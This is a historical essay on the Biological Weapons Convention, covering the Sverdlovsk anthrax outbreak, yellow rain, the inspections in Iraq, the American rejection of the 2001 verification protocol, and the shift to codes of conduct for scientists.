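In April and May 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly infects grazing animals, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, rarely, by breathing in spores. The dispute over Sverdlovsk was about how the victims caught it, because the city had a military microbiology facility, known as Compound 19.

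Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In early 1980, the Western press reported an explosion and perhaps a thousand deaths. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring and found evidence that seemed to support the reports, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The analysts thought spores had escaped from the military site.

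But they disagreed about what an escape would prove. According to the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from a 1980 White House file, most agencies on the intelligence committee thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that there was evidence of weapons stocks, but not enough to conclude that the site was currently producing any.

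Some independent scientists took the meat explanation seriously, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had advised Kissinger against biological weapons. After years of requests, he went to Moscow in 1986 to talk to doctors who had treated the victims. Soviet officials also gave their account to that year's Review Conference. In April 1988 two of the doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Two days after the first public meeting, at the National Academy of Sciences, Einsel (1988) briefed the CIA's deputy director on it in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. Meselson and three colleagues who took part in the American meetings thought the doctors had made a plausible case that needed more evidence.

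The evidence was in Sverdlovsk, and nobody abroad had a right to go and collect it.

### What the 1992 field study found

Meselson finally took a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak without those records. They compared a government list of 68 dead, drawn up to compensate the families, with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors to find out where each person had been before falling ill. Meselson had worried about how people would receive the interviewers, but "everybody gave them tea and cake," he told Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*.

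If meat had caused the outbreak, the cases should have been grouped by where families bought their food, whereas a cloud of spores would have infected people who were in the same area at the same time.

The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. It knew the home and workplace of 66 patients (not the same 66, since some had survived), and mapped where they had probably spent their days in the first week of April. It placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

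Five patients who were army reservists helped to fix the date. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes that week at a military base inside it. One diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The team then found from the city airport's records that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. In the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed wind from that direction. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April.

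Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages on the same line south of the city, as far as 50 kilometres away. The same cloud had probably infected these animals, which officials had blamed for the human outbreak. The meat story may have been so convincing because the animals really were infected.

A critic of the study objected that people kept falling ill for weeks, although the wind had changed by 3 April. But anthrax spores can remain in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease, and the number of new fatal cases fell steadily, which fits a single exposure. The argument is stronger because the wind rarely blew in that direction, so there were few other days on which the cloud could have followed that line. The team could not explain why none of the patients was younger than 24.

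The study is strong evidence about where the spores came from and when they escaped, but it does not show that the Soviet Union broke the Convention. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979, which would have been legal, and knew of no escape. Meselson and his colleagues wrote that it was still unknown what people were doing there and what caused the release.

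In May 1992, a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and the region's party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". The head of his disarmament committee publicly doubted this explanation a few months later. According to PBS, Alibek blamed the leak on staff who had failed to fit an exhaust filter. PBS also reported that Western inspectors had never been allowed into the site.

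### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that he had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. His government accused Soviet-backed forces of spraying a yellow material on villages in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the witnesses were Hmong, a people from the mountains of Laos, who had fled to camps in Thailand. They said poison had fallen like rain and people had sickened and died. The alleged poisons were trichothecenes, which are toxins made by moulds. Both the Convention and the Geneva Protocol cover them.

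The physical evidence was one leaf-and-stem sample from Cambodia, tested by one university laboratory. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified papers in *Yellow Rain* to show how it led to an accusation. Army intelligence staff thought a public announcement "ill-advised" without more tests, but went along because they were told the news would break anyway. A State Department doctor had already examined the people who fell ill where the sample came from, and attributed their symptoms to malaria, other natural disease and possibly battle fatigue.

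The case weakened as more scientists examined it. In January 1982 a British government scientist put some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and found it was almost entirely pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined more than 50 samples and found the same thing. American officials replied that the Soviets must have added pollen to their weapon.

Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen in them came from local plants, and the grains were empty husks, as they are after bees digest them. In March 1984 Seeley and Meselson went to Thailand and saw that whole colonies defecate together in flight, too high for people on the ground to notice. A news report from that year, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a five-minute shower that hit Meselson on the forehead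 and left about 200 spots per square metre.

The toxin results also proved unreliable. Two American university laboratories had reported trichothecenes in five of six environmental samples, but government laboratories, which took stricter precautions against false positives, found none in more than 100. Britain's defence laboratory was among those that found none, but the British government did not publish its results until 1986, four years after telling Parliament that it believed the charge. Canadian investigators found trichothecenes in the blood of five people in Thailand who had not been near any alleged attack, so the toxins probably occurred there naturally.

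The testimony is harder to judge. An American government team interviewed the witnesses again between 1983 and 1985. One man who had described an attack seen "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about it from others. A former resistance leader had lived for eight years in the area where most attacks had supposedly taken place, and had seen none. Earlier interviewers had mostly sought out people who claimed to have been attacked, and had not separated what those people saw from what they had heard. This does not mean that the refugees were lying or had not suffered. They had fled a war, and doctors found malaria, smoke inhalation and blast injuries among supposed victims. Bee droppings could not have caused the deaths they described, but Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that nobody had produced either a medically confirmed victim or a chemical munition.

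Most scientists came to accept the bee explanation, but the United States never withdrew the charge, according to the magazine Distillations, and the subject is still painful for many Hmong.

Outsiders could investigate yellow rain more easily than Sverdlovsk. Scientists in several countries had samples of yellow rain and could visit the forests and the refugee camps in Thailand, so they could test the accusation without Moscow's permission. At Sverdlovsk they had to rely on the Soviet government's account for thirteen years. Meselson was right about yellow rain but gave the Soviet story about contaminated meat more credit than it deserved. The weak American case in Asia probably made its much stronger case about Sverdlovsk easier to dismiss.

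### The defectors and the Russian admission

Western governments learned how large the programme was from Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, as does Hoffman (2010), a journalist who published internal Kremlin papers on the cover-up, while Zilinskas dates it to March. Until Pasechnik defected, American intelligence had grossly underestimated the programme. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

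In March 1990 the United States and Britain privately asked the Soviet government to end the programme. Over the next year and a half, American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found proof in Politburo papers that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing the matter since 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and had considered a plan to destroy the stockpiles but keep the rest of the programme.

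Yeltsin took over in January 1992 and, under American pressure, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March 1992. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. Alibek defected the same year. By September the United States and Britain were saying the work had still not stopped, and they got Russia to sign a joint statement promising access to its military laboratories.

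According to Leitenberg, it is not known whether the programme ever ended completely. Zilinskas reports that after Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials again claimed it had been purely defensive.

### Why the complaint procedures did so little

Neither accusation led to a formal complaint under Article VI, which sends complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Consultation under Article V could produce only an exchange of statements. The Soviet Union was willing to repeat its explanation for Sverdlovsk, but other members had no means of checking it.

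After Pasechnik defected, the United States and Britain had a well-placed witness but still chose to press the Soviet Union privately. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over arms control and German reunification while hardliners threatened his position, which may be why they didn't want a public confrontation. In the yellow rain case, the American government made its accusation in the press, before Congress and in speeches at the UN. An independent inquiry would have tested the American evidence as well as the Soviet denial.

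Inspectors might not have uncovered Biopreparat, because its laboratories had real civilian work to show them and the most sensitive sites belonged to the military. But they could have learned much more at Sverdlovsk. Meselson's team found the source of the outbreak using interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather records, without secret documents or access to Compound 19. Investigators could have obtained most of this evidence in 1979 if the Soviet Union had let them in.

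### The pledges of the 1980s

While Soviet biologists worked in secret, some American biologists campaigned against military research in their own country. They were alarmed by the growth of the Army's biological defence programme, whose research funding quadrupled under President Ronald Reagan. In February 1985 the Committee for Responsible Genetics (1985), a group of scientists and activists, asked Joshua Lederberg to oppose a planned laboratory in Utah for testing defences against airborne agents. The committee feared the laboratory could set off a biological arms race. Its members included Richard Novick, whose working party had raised the military danger at Asilomar ten years earlier.

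The group, later renamed the Council for Responsible Genetics, helped circulate a pledge for biologists and chemists. Signers promised not to knowingly take part in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical or biological weapons. By October 1989, more than 800 American scientists had signed.

This is better evidence for the substitution claim than anything from Asilomar, because the organisers did cite the lack of verification. They argued that without it, advances in biology were increasing suspicion between countries that defensive research was a cover for weapons. But they planned to present the signatures to the 1991 Review Conference together with a call for stronger verification, so they were not offering the pledge as a replacement for inspections. The Council for Responsible Genetics addressed its *Statement for the third conference of the biological weapons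 convention* (1991) to the conference that April.

We can't tell from the number of signatures whether anyone turned down a job or a grant. The word "knowingly" also left a large gap. Pasechnik could have signed such a pledge in good faith in 1974 and still spent his first months at the new laboratory building part of a weapons programme.

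## The attempt to add inspections and its collapse, 1991 to 2001

In September 1991 the Convention's members set up a group of government experts to find out whether compliance with a ban on biological weapons could be verified. UN inspectors had just begun looking for such weapons in Iraq, and in 1993 American, British and Russian teams were visiting one another's laboratories. The diplomats who tried to negotiate an inspection system from 1995 to 2001 could therefore draw on practical experience that the drafters of 1971 had lacked.

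### What inspectors found in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its biological weapons, chemical weapons and longer-range missiles and give them up. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check the declarations and supervise the destruction. For four years Iraq hid that it had made biological weapons.

The inspectors' best lead was growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a German inspector, managed the biological monitoring. According to The Trench's summary of her account, *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of medium before 1991, and her team found 22 tonnes of it unused. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the other 20 tonnes to diagnose infections. The inspectors didn't believe this, because the types and amounts were wrong for hospital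 work. Iraq had declared that a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed, but some of its equipment didn't fit that purpose. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that Al Hakam had made biological warfare agents.

UNSCOM's 1999 report, circulated with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), describes how Iraq built its story that the growth medium had gone to hospitals. Officials drew up papers to show that it had been sent to outlying regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace it.

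Once Iraq had admitted to the programme, most of the 20 tonnes had an explanation. The inspectors added together the medium that Iraq said it had used, the medium it said it had lost and the 22 tonnes that UNSCOM destroyed in 1996, then compared the total with the imports. At least 2.2 tonnes, about 5% of the 42 tonnes imported, remained unexplained. The true figure could have been higher, because the inspectors knew of more than 600 kilograms of imports that Iraq had never declared and might have missed others.

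Iraq's own figures were little help because it had calculated how much medium it used from how much agent it claimed to have made, and had few records of either. It also said that thieves had taken about 700 kilograms of one ingredient from a school where staff had stored it during the war. UNSCOM believed that the school had never held any medium and that Iraq had picked the figure so that no medium would be left unaccounted for.

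Comparing imports with use was therefore a good way to catch Iraq lying, but it could not prove that Iraq had stopped. After the American invasion of 2003, investigators established that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996 (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). The missing 2.2 tonnes were not part of a hidden arsenal, but nobody outside Iraq could have known that in 1999.

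The inspectors also had some luck when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled Iraq in August 1995 and Iraq then handed over a large store of documents. UNSCOM learned from them that Iraq had badly misled it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. Coe and Vaynman credit the defection with the discovery of most of the biological programme, but the inspectors seem to deserve more credit than that, since Iraq had admitted to production a month earlier.

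Kraatz-Wadsack's strongest claim is that monitoring from 1995 to 1998 deterred Iraq from restarting its biological weapons program. Inspectors lived in the country and visited sites without notice, and nobody has since found evidence of banned biological work in those years. She was judging her own operation, and sanctions may also have restrained Iraq. Still, it is the only long trial of biological monitoring, and the result was good. However, Iraq had lost a war and was under Security Council orders, and few governments would accept resident inspectors voluntarily.

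### The visits between Russia, the United States and Britain

Russia was a more realistic test of what a powerful state would accept. In a joint statement of September 1992, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to open their laboratories to one another. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. The visits then stopped because the governments could not agree on terms for entering military sites.

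Western teams therefore never reached the places they most wanted to see, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk. Unlike the inspections in Iraq, these visits were reciprocal. That helped get them started but made them harder to continue, because the United States and Britain could not ask for more access in Russia without offering more at home.

### What the experts concluded

The 1991 expert group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and listed 21 possible measures. Some work at a distance, such as reading scientific publications, studying satellite images or collecting data on equipment sales. Others require people on site, who might interview staff, audit records, take samples or leave instruments behind.

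The experts judged the measures, alone and in combination, by asking:

- how much information a measure provides and how good it is;
- whether it can distinguish banned work from permitted work;
- whether it can resolve doubts about a state's compliance;
- what technology, staff and equipment it needs;
- what it costs, and what legal, safety and organisational problems it causes;
- how it affects research, industry and trade secrets.

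In September 1993 the experts reported that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention and could be "useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence" that members were keeping to it. They did not claim that any measure could prove compliance, and most of the 21, used alone, would do poorly at distinguishing banned work from permitted work. The Iraqi case had depended on combining import data, site visits and equipment design.

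In 1994, a special conference of the members considered the findings and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

### How many alarms would be false

Even good inspectors have trouble finding rare violations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members declare 2,000 sites, two of which violate the Convention, and that inspectors visit them all. They have an 80% chance of catching a site that is in violation and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest one.

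On average, the inspectors will flag 1.6 violators (80% of 2) and about 100 honest sites (5% of 1,998), so about one flag in 63 is correct. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave about 50 false alarms. A violator who uses an undeclared site escapes, because routine visits go only to declared sites.

Inspections could still be useful despite this apparently strong argument against them, because a flag can be treated as a reason for further checks. Before the visits, each declared site had a one in 1,000 chance of being in violation. After a flag, the chance is one in 63, so inspectors can concentrate on about 100 sites instead of 2,000. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about 1.3 violators and five honest sites, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an honest plant with unusual equipment would probably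 look odd both times.

Visits may also deter violations, because a government planning a secret programme cares about its own chance of getting caught, not about how many innocent companies the inspectors bother. An 80% chance would worry most governments, but it applies only if inspectors visit the site. If they can visit only 100 of the 2,000 sites each year, chosen at random, a violator's risk of getting caught falls to 4% a year, or about one in three over a decade.

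A government could avoid even that risk by hiding the work at an undeclared site. But it would then have to buy fermenters and hire microbiologists without a vaccine factory as cover, and a defector or suspicious supplier could expose the site. Iraq instead used a cover story, which gave inspectors something to check.

### The text of 2001

The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, with about 55 states taking part. By the spring of 2001 its draft ran to 343 pages, full of square brackets marking disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a compromise text of 218 pages. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the session on his text ended with applause on 11 May.

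The text was a protocol, an additional agreement that would bind the members who joined it. It would have set up an organisation with its own inspectors. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, compared it with what the Convention offered on its own:

| | Convention alone | Convention with the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly reports, often missing or incomplete | Compulsory, with measures to make states submit them |
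| Checks on declarations | None | Analysis by staff and visits to sites chosen at random |
| Doubts about a declaration | No procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit if necessary |
| Suspicion about a facility | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, then an investigation at the facility |
| Alleged use | A possible investigation by the UN Secretary-General | An investigation at the scene |

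States would have declared their defence programmes and particularly relevant civilian sites, including some that worked with agents on an agreed list. Pearson and colleagues estimated that a typical developed country in Europe would have had to declare only tens of facilities, and it would not have had to reveal trade secrets.

The random visits would have been infrequent. They were meant to encourage accurate declarations, not to search for weapons, and the host country would have had a large say in what the visitors saw. Members could also have invited visits for technical advice. Investigations were for serious suspicions, and the three British academics expected them to be extremely rare.

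An executive council elected by the members would have decided whether to investigate. No country would have had a veto, although an accused state with enough support on the council could still have stopped an investigation. The text went further than the British draft of 1969, which had provided for veto-free inquiries only into alleged attacks.

### The American rejection

The Ad Hoc Group's final session before that year's Review Conference opened on 23 July 2001. Over 50 states supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support it "even with changes". In his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), he objected to the whole approach of copying inspection systems from other treaties.

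Mahley said that the United States had raised these concerns since 1995. Pearson and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with its earlier positions. In 1994 it had proposed a binding system with short-notice visits that could include commercial sites. In 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and an independent organisation. Less than a week before Mahley spoke, the G8 foreign ministers, including that of the United States, had welcomed efforts to agree on "enforcement and compliance measures".

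The three academics also counted the working papers that delegations had submitted. The United States had written 16 out of more than 450, against Britain's 44 and South Africa's 78. The earlier proposals are better evidence that Washington had once thought the approach could work, because a delegation can object without putting it in writing, and the academics accept that American negotiators often asked for milder provisions. George W. Bush had become president in January 2001, and a new administration is entitled to change its mind. But that does not show that the old position was wrong, so the American reasons have to be judged on their merits.

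### Whether the visits would have caught anyone

Mahley's main argument was that biology had too many relevant sites for inspectors to visit them all. A factory that makes the ingredients of chemical weapons needs recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. There are few enough such factories for inspectors to visit them all, and finding an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. He estimated that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said that they opened, closed and moved all the time.

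He argued that members would therefore declare an almost random selection of the sites that mattered and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in countries with large, open biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

Mahley was counting sites that could be misused, while his critics, who replied that a European country would declare only tens of facilities, were counting sites that states would have to declare. Their reply does not fully answer him, because both estimates could be right, in which case most of the capable sites would have stayed outside the system. Pearson and colleagues answer that the protocol would cover the most relevant ones. This would help against a programme like Biopreparat, which worked inside large institutes with real civilian business, but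 much less against a small undeclared laboratory.

Mahley's critics make a stronger case when they compare the protocol with the Convention alone, which provides for no visits. Mahley judged the protocol by whether it would detect or deter a determined violator. His critics asked whether members would be better off with it, which seems the fairer test as long as the visits do no harm.

Mahley's argument about numbers also applies mostly to declarations and random visits. An investigation starts from a specific suspicion, so the thousands of innocent sites matter much less. Mahley thought that a protocol should allow investigations of disease outbreaks, and complained that other delegations wanted to restrict them. A shorter agreement built around investigations would have avoided many of his objections, but he ruled out amending the text.

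He also claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce "useful, accurate, or complete information". Inspections in Iraq clearly produced useful information, though they support his claim that it would be incomplete.

A related objection, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists among the main American ones, was that violators could use a clean record under the protocol as political cover. This objection deserves more weight than it usually gets. In the invented example above, a violator has a 20% chance of passing its visit. UNSCOM had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, yet it gave the Security Council favourable reports about Iraq that it later had to revise. Inspectors should therefore state exactly what they checked and not certify that a country is innocent, though a government quoting them is unlikely to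 be so careful.

### Trade secrets

Mahley argued that ordinary visits could damage honest companies. An inspector who learns a plant's total capacity also learns something about the company's market and profits. The layout of the production line may be what makes the plant efficient. The text let companies protect such information, but he thought they would have to use these protections so heavily that they would seem to be hiding something. A rival or a hostile government could then spread false accusations, which the company could refute only by revealing what it wanted to protect.

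Inspectors could learn too much about an honest firm and still learn nothing about a violator. A fermenter's capacity is useful information to a competitor, but it does not show whether the contents are for vaccines or weapons.

During the 1990s, however, Britain and several other countries ran trial visits at their own facilities, including commercial ones, and generally reported that hosts could protect their secrets by controlling what the visitors saw. Because the hosts were cooperative and the visitors had no wish to embarrass them, the trials are weak evidence about visits between hostile countries, but fairly good evidence about routine visits to a vaccine factory in a country that nobody suspects. Mahley expected most visits to be of that routine kind.

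The chemical industry had already accepted international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Biotechnology companies had some reason to be more worried, because a sample of a production strain may contain most of what a competitor needs, while a chemical product is often protected by its patent or by the scale of the plant. An agreement could have addressed this by restricting sampling on routine visits. Protecting trade secrets was a good reason to negotiate hard over such rules, but not to reject every version of the text.

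### The secret defence projects

The United States had the largest biological defence programme that any of the negotiating countries had described, so it had the most to lose from outside scrutiny. Mahley said that the rules in the text would reveal too much about American defences, while their exemptions would let a violator keep significant work out of its declarations. Requiring fuller declarations would close that loophole but reveal even more about American defences.

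On 4 September 2001, six weeks after his speech, *The New York Times* disclosed several secret American projects. In Project Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000, a contractor for the CIA tested how well small bombs of a Soviet design would spread germs. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. The United States had left both projects out of its yearly reports to other members.

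The Clinton and Bush administrations considered the projects legal because their purpose was defensive, but several international lawyers disagreed. Jefferson is easier to defend because testing a vaccine is an obvious protective purpose. Article I makes no protective exception for weapons and means of delivery, so defenders of Clear Vision have to argue that a bomblet built or tested for study is not designed for hostile use, even if it works exactly like one that is.

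Officials in the Bush administration told the newspaper that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The objection about defence work was therefore sincere. But the projects also strengthened the case for inspections. If the United States had discovered another country secretly testing germ bomblets and planning to make modified anthrax, it would have wanted a better explanation than an assurance that the country's own lawyers had approved the work.

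The United States could have declared that the projects existed without publishing the results. A declaration would have removed some suspicion and done little harm, but it would also have invited questions that officials didn't want to answer. The protocol would have given other members a formal way to ask them.

### When an inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, argue that this problem explains why arms control is so rare. Governments would usually save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. Each side wants enough inspection to be sure the other is complying, but inspectors may also see things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy the inspecting side and is still safe enough for the inspected one.

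In their model, a government that signs an agreement can still arm in secret. Call the chance that this succeeds in a given period λ, and its cost k. If it fails, inspectors notice the attempt with probability τ. S is the largest reward for good behaviour that the agreement makes possible, and G is what the cheat gains from succeeding, compared with being punished. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the agreement prevents cheating if

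(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons become obvious or because inspectors catch a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With invented values of λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 60, the left side is 1 + 9τ and the right side is 5, so inspectors must have at least a 44% chance of noticing a failed attempt.

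Inspection also has an upper limit. As inspectors see more, their government's prospects in a conflict improve, until it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If that limit is at τ = 30%, no level of inspection will work, because any level low enough to be safe is too low to prevent cheating. If better procedures raise the limit to 60%, the two sides can settle on any level between 44% and 60%.

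Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as one of their cases. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had no weapons, inspectors had to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected him from assassination. The CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him at the time and had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspectors to protect himself, not to hide weapons, and that American officials misread the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

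Their more hopeful case is the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept them at home. The two governments eventually agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

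Coe and Vaynman's argument fits defence laboratories well, though they do not discuss the Biological Weapons Convention. To show that Project Jefferson was peaceful, American scientists would have had to explain which strain they were making and why, and perhaps whether the vaccine had failed. Those details would also be useful to a government planning an attack. The evidence of peaceful intent was largely the same information that the United States had reason to keep secret, and no existing sensor can separate the two.

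The argument fits a vaccine factory less well. A company may lose money if a competitor learns its methods, but this hardly changes the military balance, and governments can write rules to limit the damage. Mahley presented trade secrets and defence secrets as a single unacceptable risk. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the two are quite different. Negotiators might have agreed on fairly open visits to industry while protecting defence laboratories more heavily, but suspicious governments would have most wanted to see those laboratories.

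Coe and Vaynman also suggest that a trusted third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a state was complying. The organisation in Tóth's text was supposed to fill roughly this role. But the CIA had used UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes, so governments had a recent reason to doubt that international inspectors would keep what they saw confidential.

### The end of the negotiations

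Many governments knew that the United States disliked the text, but according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002), few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. Pearson, Dando and Sims urged the other members to finish the protocol that year without the Americans, but hardly anyone was willing to try. The group then tried to write a report on its work and could not agree on that either (Acronym Institute, 2001).

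The talks might have failed even without Mahley's speech. Several delegations wanted countries that joined the protocol to be free of separate export controls, such as those that supplier states coordinate informally through the Australia Group. The United States refused to weaken these controls under any circumstances. In the week of the speech, one delegation was still demanding that the text drop its references to protecting trade secrets. The 50 or so states that praised Tóth's text had accepted it as a basis for decisions, which did not mean they were ready to sign it.

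The American rejection ended the negotiations, but it was not the only reason the convention lacks inspections. Without the rejection, members would at least have found out whether they could settle their remaining disputes. By rejecting every possible revision, the United States also ruled out a smaller agreement on investigations, though its arguments did little to discredit one.

The Review Conference opened in November 2001 and in December suspended its work for a year. By then, the United States had proposed measures for each country to take at home, including codes of conduct for scientists.

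## Codes of conduct and teaching in place of inspections, 2001 to 2026

On 1 November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed seven ways to strengthen the Convention. His government had ended the talks on an inspection protocol in July, and in October letters containing anthrax spores had killed four people in the United States. In *Statement on Strengthening the International Regime Against Biological Weapons* (Bush, 2001), he asked the other members to devise, among other things, "a code of ethical conduct that would have universal recognition" for bioscientists.

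### The American alternative to the protocol

Bush did not mention the protocol, but John Bolton, his under secretary of state for arms control, discussed it at length when the Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November. The State Department's International Information Programs printed the speech in *Bolton Says Iraq, North Korea Violate Biological Weapons Pact* (2001). Bolton accused Iraq, North Korea and several other states of having biological weapons programmes, and said the protocol would have given such states a "safe harbor" by letting them claim to comply.

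Bolton proposed instead that each country make biological weapons work a crime, control who could handle dangerous organisms, and look into national oversight of high-risk experiments. He also called for a professional code of conduct for scientists who work with pathogens. He argued that these steps would keep pathogens away from people who might misuse them and punish those who did, something "none of the measures in the draft BWC Protocol would do". Countries could also act quickly, without waiting for a long negotiation.

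The government that had stopped the protocol offered a code of conduct as part of a replacement and compared the two in public. This is the most direct evidence so far for the claim that biologists got codes and reviews because they didn't get inspectors.

However, the proposal came from a government, not from scientists taking on a duty that diplomats had abandoned. The anthrax letters were also a good reason to worry about individual scientists, regardless of what happened to the protocol. Bush cited the attacks of that autumn, and Bolton cited both the attacks and the protocol's weaknesses, so it is hard to say how much the attacks and the weaknesses each contributed to the proposal.

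Although he rejected the protocol, Bolton proposed requiring members to accept international inspectors whenever the UN Secretary-General decided that a suspicious outbreak or an alleged attack needed investigating. Britain had wanted something similar in 1969. Bolton claimed that the protocol contemplated almost none of his measures, but he was wrong on this point, because it included investigations at the scene of an alleged attack.

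### What the members agreed to discuss

The Review Conference resumed in November 2002. On 14 November its members agreed by consensus to meet every year from 2003 to 2005 "to discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action on" five topics. The mandate takes up less than a page of the BWC Fifth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002). As the Acronym Institute noticed at the time, the topics were a subset of what Bolton had proposed. A comparison with Bush's list shows which parts survived:

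| Bush's proposal, November 2001 | Topic of the yearly meetings |
|---|---|
| Criminal laws, with extradition | National measures, including criminal law (2003) |
| National oversight of the security and genetic engineering of pathogens | Security and oversight of pathogens and toxins (2003) |
| A UN procedure to investigate outbreaks and alleged attacks | Better "capabilities" for investigating them (2004) |
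| Disease control and expert teams for outbreaks | Disease surveillance and response (2004) |
| A code of ethical conduct | Codes of conduct for scientists (2005) |
| Responsible conduct in using and shipping pathogens | No topic of its own |
| Procedures for doubts about compliance | None |

The members therefore stopped discussing whether any of them was cheating, the main subject of the previous decade. They kept investigations on the list, but only to discuss improving capabilities. They dropped Bolton's idea that states should have to let inspectors in.

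Tibor Tóth, who had written the compromise text of the protocol, chaired the first year of the new meetings. Many delegates accepted the plan because they had feared that the members would not meet at all before 2006. The Acronym Institute complained that the 2002 session had not tried to finish the general review of the treaty that the conference was supposed to produce.

Each year's work began with two weeks of expert talks, followed by a one-week meeting of the member states. Every conclusion required consensus. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of campaign groups, pointed out in its *MX report #6*, written during the 2008 round, that officials could take an idea home or ignore it, but the meeting could not recommend that every member adopt it. The network called this the "greatest strength and greatest weakness" of the process. Governments talked more freely because nothing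 they heard could bind them.

In 2005 Britain chaired the talks on codes. National science academies and professional societies joined the expert meeting in June, and the members reached their conclusions in December. According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005), the members agreed that codes should be simple, broad enough in scope, compatible with national law and useful to people making decisions, and should not hinder discovery. They also said codes should be reviewed regularly and evaluated for effectiveness, but did not specify who should do this.

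The talks also showed that many biologists would first need to learn that the Convention existed. In 2006, the BWC Sixth Review Conference urged members to include information about the Convention in medical, scientific and military teaching and to support codes of conduct. It also set the next round of yearly talks. One topic for 2008 covered "Oversight, education, awareness raising" and codes intended to prevent the misuse of research. Experts met that August, and the member states met in December. According to UN Geneva's *Refinement, Structure and Focus* (2008), the December meeting consolidated the experts' work, and its other topic was laboratory safety and security.

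### What the academies asked of scientists

The treaty's members never wrote a code themselves. The fullest early answer to their question came from the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies that later became the InterAcademy Partnership. According to Koos van der Bruggen, who worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy, the network first considered writing a single code for all its academies. It settled for five principles that each academy could turn into its own code.

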